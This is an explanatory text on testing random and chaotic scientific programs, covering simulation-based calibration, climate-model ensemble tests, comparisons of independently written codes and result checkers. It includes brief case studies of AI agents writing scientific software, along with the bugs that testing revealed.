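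## Statistical checks for random and chaotic programs

Two correct runs of a program can give different answers. Some programs use random numbers, so their output changes with the seed. Others solve chaotic equations, which amplify rounding errors. For example, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) doubles a small error in x at every step, on average. Two runs that start out differing only in the sixteenth digit are unrelated after about 55 steps. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can cause a difference that small.

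Comparing runs of random or chaotic programs digit by digit would lead testers to reject correct ones. It is better to test whether the outputs come from the right distribution. Theory sometimes gives that distribution, as it does for the kinetic energy of simulated molecules. Otherwise, testers need a check that doesn't require knowing it.

### Ranking a known value among the draws

Bayesian statistics has such a check. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what a researcher believes about an unknown quantity before seeing any data. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, which describes what the researcher should believe afterwards. Realistic models rarely have a formula for the posterior, so researchers use programs called *samplers*, which produce a long list of values that should follow the posterior.

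Some models are simple enough that the posterior has a formula. For example, if the unknown quantity μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement y equals μ plus a normal error with variance 1, then the posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance ½.

One way to test a sampler is to choose a value of μ, simulate y from it, and check whether the 95% posterior interval contains the chosen value. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), one such trial means little, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. A wrong program can also pass almost every trial. If someone typed 10 for both variances, for example, the intervals would be about three times too wide and would almost always contain the true value.

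*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a proper test with many trials. In the example, the test works as follows.

1. Draw a value μ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a measurement y from μ*.
3. Run the sampler on y to get, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than μ*. This is the *rank* of μ*, from 0 to 99.
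5. Repeat the first four steps many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, all 100 ranks are equally likely, so the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. For any given y, the values of μ* that could have produced it follow the posterior, and so do a correct sampler's draws. This makes μ* one of 100 independent draws from the same distribution, equally likely to take any place among them. Talts and colleagues prove this for any model, and the tester does not need to know the posterior.

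The shape of the histogram also helps diagnose the fault. The table gives the share of ranks in each part of the range for the example model after many repetitions.

| Sampler | Lowest tenth | Each of the two middle tenths | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Posterior half as wide as it should be | 26% | 5% | 26% |
| Posterior twice as wide as it should be | under 1% | 19% | under 1% |
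| Draws too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | about 9% | 4% |
| Ignores the data and returns the prior | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the posterior is too narrow, μ* often lies above or below all or nearly all of the draws, so the histogram is U-shaped. This fault is serious because it makes the researcher overconfident. In the example, the program's 95% intervals contain the true value only 67% of the time.

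Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions for each bar of the histogram, or 200 for ten bars. A correct sampler then puts about 20 ranks in each bar, and chance rarely takes a bar below 10 or above 31. The sampler with half the correct width would put about 52 in each end bar. But if the posterior were only 5% too narrow, the end bars would hold about 22, too few to distinguish from chance. More repetitions detect smaller errors. Each one requires another run of the sampler, but the repetitions are independent, so a tester can run them in parallel. Talts and colleagues' examples took a few hours at most on computing clusters.

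Talts and colleagues used INLA, a fast approximate method, to map HIV prevalence in Kenya. The histogram of ranks from 1,000 repetitions looked acceptable, but a plot of their cumulative share showed that low ranks were slightly too common, which indicated a small bias. Talts and colleagues still considered the method good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was around 5.4%, but unsuitable for a country where it was 0.1%.

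The check can also reject correct samplers. Most samplers build a *Markov chain*, in which each draw depends on the one before. Neighbouring draws are therefore similar, so μ* falls below or above all the draws too often. Testers avoid these false rejections by *thinning* the chain, keeping only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

Two earlier methods used the same relation between prior and posterior. In 2004 John Geweke proposed alternating between simulating data and drawing parameters with the sampler, then comparing the parameters with the prior. This combined chain often converges slowly, so it is hard to know when the comparison is valid. In 2006 Samantha Cook, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin calculated the fraction of the posterior that lies below the true value, which should be uniformly distributed. With a finite number of draws, the fraction is often exactly 0 or 1,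 which their test could not handle. Counting ranks removes this problem. When Talts and colleagues applied the 2006 test to a simple regression in Stan, a widely used sampling program that is very accurate for such problems, it wrongly indicated a serious fault.

### A sampler that ignores the data

The last row of the table shows the method's weak point. A sampler that ignores y and returns the prior still passes, because its draws and μ* both come from the prior, so every rank is again equally likely. Several researchers concluded that simulation-based calibration could never detect this fault.

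Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that testers miss the fault only because they rank the parameters alone. Since μ* is usually high when y is high and low when y is low, it ranks above most of the prior draws in the first case and below most of them in the second, and the two errors cancel in the overall histogram. Their remedy is to rank a quantity that also depends on the data. They recommend the *likelihood*, which measures how probable the observed data are under a given parameter value.

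In the example, values closer to y have a higher likelihood. With a correct sampler, μ* fits y better than a given draw exactly half the time. With a sampler that returns the prior, μ* fits better about 70% of the time, because y came from μ* and is unrelated to the draws. When Modrák and colleagues tried this on a similar model with two parameters, they could detect the fault from the likelihood after a handful of simulations, while the ranks of the parameters looked normal.

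Faults that lose only part of the data are harder to catch. With three observations, one of which the sampler ignored, the likelihood revealed the fault after about 20 simulations. With 20 observations, it barely showed the fault after 1,000. The likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed it fairly quickly, but a tester would have to suspect the right observation. An off-by-one index could cause this fault. In a large data set, losing one point may change the posterior too little for any practical number of simulations to reveal the fault.

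Calibration checks using the likelihood were also slow to reveal a real mistake that Modrák and colleagues took from a Stan users' forum. The task was to sample a set of proportions in increasing order. One solution used a change-of-variables formula with an exponent that was too small by one. The results were only somewhat biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the mistake. Calibration checks revealed it most quickly when they used the smallest proportion or the prior density, because the mistake affected the prior.

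Modrák and colleagues prove that one data-dependent quantity, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the program's own, can in principle expose any wrong posterior. But a tester who could calculate that ratio would already have an oracle. In practice, testers choose a few quantities to check, and each extra one adds to the risk of a false alarm. Modrák and colleagues found it hard to think of an accidental mistake that checks of the parameters and the likelihood would both miss, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

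As with manufactured solutions, the test misses a mistake made on both sides, so the ranks are still uniform if someone types 10 for both variances in the simulator as well as in the model. The method also does not test whether the model suits real data, which is a question of validation. It averages over all the data sets that the prior makes plausible, so a sampler could pass and still fail on the one data set a researcher has. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version that checks the inference conditional on the observed data.

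### A bias that the averages did not show

A recent case shows how much calibration can add to a comparison with trusted software. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight projects in which AI agents worked on scientific software. In one, Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had the model GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, a statistics package that marketing researchers use to model how people choose between products. The new version, bayesm-rs, is written in Rust. Bai and Ho gave the model little guidance and often just told it to "continue".

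Bai and Ho used the original package as a reference implementation to check the rewrite. They did not expect identical output because both versions draw random numbers. Instead, they compared the average of each main parameter and allowed a difference of up to 0.25 posterior standard deviations. On data about 332 people's choices of digital camera, the largest difference in a run of 100,000 draws was 0.177.

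The agents then added NUTS, a sampler missing from the original package that uses the slope of the posterior to choose its moves. On simulated data with four and eight parameters per person, its averages differed from those of the older sampler by at most 0.095 standard deviations. It also passed the usual convergence tests. But simulation-based calibration gave a tilted histogram for a covariance parameter, which describes how preferences vary from person to person. A bug in the agents' code for building the sampler's path through the parameter space biased this parameter, which the comparison of averages did not include. After the bug was fixed, the histogram was flat.

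Calibration did not find every fault in the new samplers. They are supposed to take large steps in directions where the posterior is wide and small steps where it is narrow, but the code did the reverse. The tests above did not reveal the mistake because all the parameters had posteriors of similar width. It appeared in a different model, where one parameter's posterior was about nine times wider than the others. That parameter barely moved, and the run failed to converge.

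High overall agreement hid mistakes in another extension, which predicts people's preferences from their characteristics. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original program's, but the averages of 11 of the 14 coefficients differed by more than the permitted 0.25 standard deviations. The agents had used one fixed number in place of a rule that adapts to each coefficient.

Finally, Bai and Ho calibrated every corrected sampler with 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model and found ranks consistent with a uniform distribution. Their final histograms pool the ranks of all the parameters checked in each sampler, so an upward bias in one parameter could offset a downward bias in another. They followed the procedure of Talts and colleagues and mention no data-dependent quantities, so this calibration alone might not detect a sampler that ignored the data, but the comparison of averages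 would.

### Comparing a climate model with itself

Chaos also complicates the testing of climate models, which are much larger programs. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015. Moving it to a new computer or changing the compiler, the software that translates the code into machine instructions, alters the last digits of its results, and these small differences grow because the model is chaotic. To check such a change, developers used to simulate about 400 years on the new system, compare the results with those from a trusted machine, and ask a senior climate scientist to approve them.

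In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015), Baker, Hammerling and colleagues replaced this with a statistical test of the model's atmosphere. They ran an accepted version of the model 151 times on a trusted machine, simulating one year each time and changing only the starting temperatures, by random amounts of about 10⁻¹⁴. Within hours, these differences grew to the size of the errors in weather forecasters' starting data, so the 151 runs show how much the results vary by chance.

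For each run, Baker and colleagues averaged each of 120 variables over the globe and the year. Many of these averages rise and fall together, so they used *principal component analysis* to combine them into quantities that are uncorrelated across the 151 runs. This also makes the test sensitive to unusual combinations of values. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of heavy rain and no cloud, each of which may be normal on its own.

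To test a new version, a developer runs it three times and calculates the first 50 components for each run. A component fails in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean. The new version fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

The rule is complicated because about two of the 50 components fall outside the limits by chance in a typical correct run. The chance that a given component fails in two or more of three runs is only about 0.6%. If the components were independent and normally distributed, the chance of three or more doing so would be about 0.35%. Baker and colleagues used simulation to estimate the false-alarm rate at 0.5%.

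They then tried changes whose effects they thought they knew. Five harmless ones, such as a different compiler, all passed. Climate scientists also supplied 11 changes to the model's settings that they expected to alter the climate. Ten failed, most with more than 20 components out of range. The eleventh, a change in how strongly the model smooths horizontal differences, passed. It probably affected small-scale extremes such as heavy rainfall, which hardly show in a yearly global average.

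If real mistakes were as easy to detect as these 11 changes, a pass would lower a 20% chance of a fault to about 2%. But the scientists chose changes with substantial effects, and many coding mistakes have smaller effects.

The test also found real errors. Mira was the only supported computer to fail an early version of the test, and the investigation led to a mistake in the code that generates random clouds. The mistake appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the others. Later, developers installed a new version of the sea-ice code that was not supposed to change the simulated climate. This version failed the test on every supported machine, and the developers found several errors that separate tests of the ice code had missed.

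Other failures were ambiguous. Three of nine set-ups on other computers failed, with four or five components out of range. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of these computers, some results were passes and others were failures. An ensemble built with one compiler on one machine may not include all the harmless variation that other machines produce.

Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, greatly reduced the test's computing time by stopping each run after nine time steps, or 4.5 simulated hours, instead of a year. Price-Broncucia and colleagues extended this version to another atmospheric model. They also explain that too small an ensemble overestimates the spread of the most variable components, which hides faults, and underestimates the spread of the least variable ones, which causes false alarms. Averaging over the globe can also hide changes that the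 test should catch, as it did in an earlier study of an ocean model.

Every version of the test checks consistency with the accepted ensemble, which may itself be wrong. Baker and colleagues write that nobody can be sure it is "correct", and they rely partly on the experience of the model's scientists. If a coding mistake has been in CESM for ten years, all 151 runs contain it. A new version that keeps the mistake will pass, and one that corrects it may fail. When developers change the science on purpose, which happened several times a year in 2015, they build a new ensemble, and any mistake in that change becomes part of the new standard. To find such mistakes, they need a standard from outside the model, such as an independently written program.

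## Comparing independently written codes

Comparing a program with one written independently is a useful test because the two teams will probably make different mistakes. Suppose both teams' programs for the cooling rod give 52.4 °C at the midpoint after an hour. If that figure is wrong, the teams must have made mistakes with the same effect, which seems unlikely. This argument assumes that the errors are *independent*, meaning that when one program fails on some input, the other is no more likely than usual to fail there.

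If two programs are each wrong on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of inputs. Comparing their outputs would miss even fewer errors, because two wrong answers usually differ. But if the second program shares half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 0.5% of inputs, 50 times as often. If they also give the same wrong answers on those inputs, agreement only halves the chance that an output is wrong, from 1% to about 0.5%.

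### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers also use separately written programs to make running systems safer, a method called *N-version programming*. Several versions process the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Some proponents argued that having several versions would also make testing cheap, because testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accept every output on which the versions agreed.

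*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tests whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million more random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

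Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if their errors had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on all of them, although less than one shared failure would be expected for that pair if their errors were independent.

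Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry or arithmetic. To decide whether three echoes lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180° also means a straight line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the shared faults survive.

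Their figures also show that comparison can be a good check. On average, a version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If the versions had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on about 0.4. Comparing two random versions would have revealed at least 98% of one version's failures. But the result depends heavily on the pair, and comparing the Virginia version that had 323 failures with the matching Irvine version might have revealed none of them.

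The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

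Each extra version used to cost about as much as the first, which limited the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models write them cheaply. The extra versions are useful only if the models make different mistakes.

### Nine seismic packages

The missile program's results were all yes or no, but most scientific programs compute numbers. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compares nine commercial packages for processing seismic data on the same input. Oil companies use such packages to turn echoes from underground rock into a picture of its layers. The developers were competitors who kept their code secret, so they wrote their packages separately, but many of the algorithms came from the same published mathematics.

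Hatton and his colleague Andy Roberts wrote a 46-page document that fixed the order of processing and the value of every setting. The data passed through 14 published algorithms in turn, and they compared the packages after each one. After the first step, which only converted the data to another number format, the packages agreed to within 0.001%. By the fourth comparison the spread was around 8%. Between the sixth and the tenth it rose to between 30% and 100%, and it was about 100% at the point where geologists would interpret the result. The nine pictures were different enough that a company could have drilled a $20 million well in the wrong place.

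Hatton compared this loss of precision with other sources of disagreement.

| What differs between the runs | Significant figures that agree |
|---|---|
| Only single-precision rounding | 6 |
| Computer and compiler, same package | 4 |
| Version of one package under continual development | 1–2 |
| Independently written packages | 1 |

Differences between computers were therefore much too small to explain the disagreement. There was also direct evidence of coding mistakes. The packages' outputs were often shifted by one or two time samples, which is characteristic of an off-by-one indexing error. Hatton and Roberts removed these shifts before calculating the spread. They also reported several discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time, and correcting it made the discrepancy disappear. The researchers followed up only some of the disagreement, so faults may not have caused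 all of it.

In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) report that disagreement among nine packages grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were not random. The results fell into groups, and different packages were furthest from the rest at different stages, so a tester could not pick the most reliable package and trust it throughout.

### Fifteen codes for crystals

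Physicists have made much larger comparisons of programs that calculate the properties of materials with *density-functional theory*. This theory simplifies quantum mechanics by working with the overall density of electrons instead of tracking how every electron affects every other. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so researchers choose an approximation, called a functional. Programs that use the same functional solve the same equations, so all correct ones should give the same answer.

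In 2016 Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues published *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids*, which compared 15 codes on 71 crystals, each made of a single element. All the codes used the same functional. For each crystal, a code computed how the energy E depends on the volume V. The researchers lined up the lowest points of two codes' curves and measured the typical distance between them:

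Δ = √(average of [E₁(V) − E₂(V)]²)

The average covers volumes within 6% of the equilibrium volume V₀. If Δ is small, the two codes also give similar values for the crystal's size and stiffness.

To decide which values of Δ count as small, the researchers calculated Δ between two sets of precise laboratory measurements of copper, silver and gold and got 1.0 millielectronvolt (meV) per atom. They concluded that codes within 1 or 2 meV of each other give the same result for practical purposes, unless a few elements differ much more than the rest. The codes that treat all the electrons explicitly differed by at most 1 meV on average over the 71 crystals, which corresponds to a difference in volume of about 0.4%.

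Most codes save time by replacing the electrons near each nucleus with a *pseudopotential*, a smoother force that should have the same effect on the outer electrons. Recent pseudopotentials agreed with the all-electron codes about as well as those codes agreed with each other, but some older ones did much worse. Published values for the spacing in a silicon crystal once varied by 0.05 ångströms, while the newer methods agreed to within 0.01 ångströms.

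*How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 960 crystals, with four of the pure element and six of its oxides for each of the first 96 elements. Most of these crystals are not stable in nature, but like manufactured solutions, they need not be realistic to be useful for verification. Two all-electron codes, FLEUR and WIEN2k, provided the reference. Their volumes were within 0.3% of each other for all but five crystals. By the researchers' stricter standard, roughly equivalent to a 0.1% difference in volume, agreement was excellent for 883 of the 960.

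Both codes use the same general method, so a weakness in that method could affect both. The comparison also required identical settings. One setting, called smearing, blurs the boundary between occupied and empty electron states to make the calculation easier. For one crystal form of erbium, changing the smearing within a single code moved the minimum energy to a very different volume. Two correct codes could therefore give different results if they used different smearing.

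Developers used the reference data to improve their pseudopotentials. In one library, they replaced the pseudopotentials for 14 elements with ones from other libraries that matched the reference better. Such choices can remove real errors, but they also make later agreement on the same crystals weaker evidence, because the developers selected for it. Similarly, programmers comparing two codes tend to stop looking for mistakes once the results match, even if one mistake has hidden another.

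Agreement on one property is also weak evidence of agreement on others. Bosoni and colleagues warn that the energy released when an oxide forms, if calculated from their data, can be wrong by up to 1 electronvolt per atom, because the settings are consistent only between different volumes of the same crystal. *Reproducibility of Hybrid Density Functional Calculations for Equation-of-State Properties and Band Gaps* (2022) notes that the codes' agreement on the functional Lejaeghere and colleagues tested may not carry over to hybrid functionals, which are more complex and require further numerical approximations.

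### A flaw shared by a family of codes

Astrophysicists have found a case in which many codes shared a flaw. In the Santa Barbara cluster comparison, published in 1999, researchers simulated the formation of one galaxy cluster with 12 codes, all starting from the same conditions. The results agreed best for the dark matter and worst for the X-rays from the hot gas, but even for the X-rays, codes with enough resolution agreed to within a factor of 2.

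Some of the remaining differences depended on the type of code. Grid codes divide space into cells and calculate the flow of gas between them. Codes based on *smoothed particle hydrodynamics* represent the gas as moving particles and calculate its density by averaging over neighbouring particles. The grid codes generally gave a higher gas entropy in the centre of the cluster than the particle codes, which suggested that the grid codes mixed or heated the gas more.

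In 2007 Oscar Agertz and colleagues used a simpler problem, a cold, dense cloud of gas in a hot wind, to trace a difference of this kind. In the grid codes, ripples grew on the cloud's surface and the wind tore it apart, but in the standard particle codes the cloud survived much longer. The particle method created false pressure forces where the density changed sharply. These forces opened a gap between the cloud and the wind, so the two could hardly mix.

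Different teams had written the particle codes, and each code could have implemented the method without error. Comparing only these codes would have shown good agreement on the wrong result. The flaw appeared only in comparisons with codes that used a different method, and developers have since modified the particle method to reduce the false forces.

### Seven years over supercooled water

Even when a comparison reveals an error, finding it can take years. *The war over supercooled water* (Physics Today, 2018) describes such a case. Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C. In the early 1990s Gene Stanley of Boston University proposed that it then has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. This is hard to test in a laboratory because water freezes almost instantly below about −40 °C, but a simulation can calculate the water's free energy at each density. Each liquid form appears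 as a separate minimum in the free energy.

Around 2009 Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton ran simulations of water that showed two liquids. At a conference in 2011, David Chandler of the University of California, Berkeley presented simulations by his graduate student David Limmer that showed only one. Both groups had used ST2, a model of the forces between water molecules, so their results should have agreed. At first many physicists believed Chandler, who had the greater reputation.

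The groups exchanged arrangements of molecules to confirm that they were using the same model, and Limmer corresponded for months with the student who had run the Princeton simulations, but they did not find the cause of the disagreement. Chandler and Limmer came to believe that the Princeton runs were too short and that the second liquid was ice that had not finished forming. They argued this in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition*.

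The Princeton group made its programs three or four times faster, ran longer simulations and repeated the calculation with half a dozen methods, and still found two liquids. At a conference in 2013 Jeremy Palmer, a member of the group, suggested that the Berkeley code had a bug. The group asked for the code later that year but did not get it until 2016, after Chandler had written in *Nature* that the scripts were freely available on request. Palmer picked out three or four suspicious places in about a week, and by the summer the group had found the error.

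The Berkeley program used *hybrid Monte Carlo*. It gives the molecules random velocities, simulates their motion for a short time, and accepts or rejects the new arrangement with a probability of

min(1, exp[−(ΔK + ΔU)/k_BT])

where ΔK and ΔU are the changes in kinetic and potential energy. This rule is correct only if the starting velocities follow the distribution that theory gives for the temperature T. The Berkeley program instead generated them by swapping the velocities of atoms between pairs of molecules. As Palmer, Poole and colleagues explain in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, this failed to account for the fact that ST2 molecules are rigid. At a target of 300 K, the molecules' movement had a temperature of about 597 K and their rotation only about 3 K.

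A rigid molecule has three ways to move and three ways to rotate, so its total kinetic energy corresponds to the average of its translational and rotational temperatures, which is 300 K. A check on the total would therefore have passed, as with the faulty thermostats, but the equipartition test would have failed badly. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition* (2018) reports that three checks based on statistical mechanics easily detect the error. Running such checks on the Berkeley code could have shortened the dispute by years.

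With the correct starting velocities, the Berkeley program also produced two liquids. Limmer still defends the original work and says that starting velocities need not follow a particular distribution. Palmer and colleagues agree that other distributions are possible, but point out that each needs its own acceptance rule, and the Berkeley program used the standard rule. Other groups have since confirmed the Princeton result, which establishes that the ST2 model has two liquid forms. Debenedetti expects that only experiments can settle whether real water does.

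### How close is close enough

Two correct codes rarely agree to the last digit, so the tester has to decide how large a difference to accept, using estimates of each code's numerical error. If refinement tests give estimated errors of 0.3% for one code and 0.4% for the other, a difference of up to 0.7% is consistent with both being correct. A larger difference means that a code has a fault or that an error estimate is too low. The difference should also shrink as both grids become finer. If it settles at a nonzero value, the codes are converging to different solutions. For codes that use random numbers, the tester has to compare distributions instead of single values.

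Lejaeghere and colleagues based their tolerance on the spread between experiments. A tolerance can also be based on how closely established codes agree. Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes an example in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, an article published by the AI company Anthropic. The company's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a *Boltzmann solver*, a program that simulates light, neutrinos, ordinary matter and dark matter in the early universe and predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Unlike the standard solvers, it was meant to calculate how its predictions change with each input, which makes fitting them to observations much faster.

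Mishra-Sharma chose CLASS as the reference implementation and set a target of 0.1% agreement, which is about how closely the two standard solvers, CLASS and CAMB, typically agree. A much stricter target might have forced Claude to copy the numerical peculiarities of CLASS, while a looser one would have allowed errors larger than the difference between the two solvers.

After Claude had worked for a few days, the solver's outputs agreed with CLASS to better than 1%, a looser standard than the original target. Mishra-Sharma does not consider the program ready for production because it does not match CLASS closely enough in every regime. For part of the project, Claude tested the program with only one set of cosmological parameters, which greatly reduced the chance of finding bugs. Similarly, a cooling rod program that ignored the input diffusivity and always used copper's would match a reference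 on every copper rod.

The new solver is also not independent of CLASS, because Claude used the CLASS source code as the reference when testing it. As with the climate model's ensemble, any mistake in the reference becomes part of the standard. The agreement between CLASS and CAMB is better evidence that CLASS has no large mistake, though both programs could contain the same one.

### Why specialists rate the comparison low

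Specialists in code verification usually prefer other tests to code-to-code comparison. The documentation of Nalu, a fluid flow simulator, describes such comparison as "not considered rigorous" because the other code has its own errors, such as those from discretisation and iteration. The documentation recommends testing against exact and manufactured solutions, which let a tester measure the error directly.

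The heated rod from the refinement test shows the difficulty. Suppose a tester does not know the exact midpoint value and uses another code as the reference, and that code gives the same value as the program does at h = 0.025. The program then differs from the reference by 0.0077512 at h = 0.1 and by 0.0015445 at h = 0.05, which gives an observed order of 2.33 instead of 2. Refining the grid from h = 0.025 to h = 0.0125 makes the program about four times more accurate than the reference, but the difference between them grows from zero to about 0.0004.

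Comparing independently written codes is often the only way to test a program at full complexity. Manufactured solutions check the equations with smooth, artificial problems, and usually cover only some combinations of options. A comparison can use the real problem, with its shocks, irregular boundaries and input files. Lejaeghere and colleagues had no absolute reference for their crystals, so they compared codes in pairs. Hatton knew of Knight and Leveson's results, but still called independent implementations "a considerable step in the right direction".

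The evidence supports this defence mainly when codes disagree. The seismic comparison led developers to faults that had been in their packages for some time, and the water comparison showed that one of two respected groups was wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on how much the codes share, including numerical methods, libraries and the textbooks their developers used. For the gas cloud in a hot wind, agreement between a grid code and a particle code would be better evidence than agreement among ten particle codes.

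## Answers that are easier to check than to compute

Some answers can be checked without a second program, because confirming them takes far less work than finding them. Finding the prime factors of a 600-digit number can take an enormous computation, but a computer can multiply two proposed factors in a fraction of a second. A *checker* is a program that verifies one output in this way. Testers usually run a program on some inputs and infer from the results how it will behave on others. A checker's result applies only to the output it checked, but it holds regardless of who wrote the program or how many faults the program has elsewhere.

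### A random question about a matrix product

The usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices A and B takes n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but none yet found takes only about n² steps. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a proposed product C with about 3n² multiplications. The checker fills a vector r with random zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with Cr, without ever computing AB.

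Suppose A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The product is [[19,22],[43,50]], but a faulty program swaps the top two entries and returns C = [[22,19],[43,50]]. The checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1,0), A(Br) is (19,43) and Cr is (22,43), so the checker rejects C. It also rejects C with r = (0,1). With r = (1,1), both sides are (41,93) and the wrong answer passes, as it does with r = (0,0). One trial therefore catches this fault half the time.

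A wrong product C passes the check with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C, and suppose the entry d in row i and column j of D is not zero. The check passes only if Dr = 0, where r is a random vector of 0s and 1s. Row i of Dr is d·rⱼ plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. With the other entries of r fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The probability that 20 independent trials all give a false pass is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For n = 10,000, the 20 trials take 6 billion multiplications instead of the trillion needed to recompute AB by the standard method.

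This bound holds for every possible mistake because it depends on the checker's random choices, not on the kinds of mistake programmers make. If the product initially has a 20% chance of being wrong, that chance falls to less than one in four million after 20 passes. The checker must choose r after C is fixed, since a program given r in advance could construct a wrong C that passes the check.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, in which a correct product always passes. With rounded numbers, the two sides differ slightly even if C is as accurate as possible, so the tester must allow a tolerance τ. The bound of one half then holds only if some entry of C is wrong by more than 2τ. Smaller errors may pass every time, which matters most when a program searches through many answers and keeps any that a loose check accepts.

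### Programs that check their work

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) generalized this idea. Its checker takes a program, one input and a confidence parameter k, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If the output for the given input is wrong, the checker must report a fault with at least that probability. If that output is right but the program fails on other inputs, either verdict is allowed. The checker must also be faster than the program, so that it cannot simply solve the problem again.

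A program might have to decide whether two networks are identical except for the labels on their nodes. If it gives a relabelling that turns one into the other, the checker can try it. If it answers that they are different, there is no relabelling to try, so the checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled network matches the first. If the networks really differ, a correct program answers yes when the checker picked the first and no when it picked the second. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue to which one the checker picked, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the error.

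Shuffling labels is a metamorphic relation, but this one has a proven limit on false passes. A US National Science Foundation grant abstract on Grantome describes program checking as a middle ground between formal verification, which is hard, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee. The project planned to develop checkers for scientific computing, especially for linear programming, which means maximising a weighted sum within limits on other weighted sums.

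A solver can supply a *certificate*, extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without recomputing it. For example, a linear program might maximize 3x + 2y where x and y cannot be negative, x + y is at most 4, and x is at most 2. The solver reports a maximum of 10, at x = 2 and y = 2. It is easy to confirm that this point obeys the limits, but the checker must also confirm that no other point does better. The solver can supply the numbers 2 and 1 as a certificate. Adding 2 times the limit on x + y to 1 times the limit on x gives 2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·4 + 2, which is 3x + 2y ≤ 10, so no point does better. Every linear program that has a best answer also has a certificate of this kind.

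### Small residual, large error

Equations seem to offer the easiest check of all, since anyone can put the computed answer back in and calculate the residual. For the linear equations Ax = b and a computed answer x̃, the residual is b − Ax̃. Take

A = [[1,1],[1,1.0001]] and b = (2, 2.0001)

The exact answer is (1,1). The answer x̃ = (2,0) gives Ax̃ = (2,2), so its residual is only (0, 0.0001), even though both components are wrong by 1. Each equation describes a line, and the two lines are almost parallel, so a point can lie very close to both and still be far from where they cross.

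The error e = x − x̃ satisfies Ae = b − Ax̃, so it equals the inverse matrix A⁻¹ times the residual. Write ‖A‖ for the largest factor by which A can enlarge a vector, measured by the vector's largest entry. Here ‖A‖ is 2.0001 and ‖A⁻¹‖ is 20,001. Their product is the *condition number* κ, about 40,000, and it links the two quantities:

relative error ≤ κ × relative residual

The relative residual of (2,0) is about 0.00005, so the formula allows a relative error of up to 200%, and the actual error is 100%. For the matrix [[1,1],[1,−1]], κ is only 2, and a residual of 0.0001 guarantees that no component of the solution is wrong by more than 0.0001.

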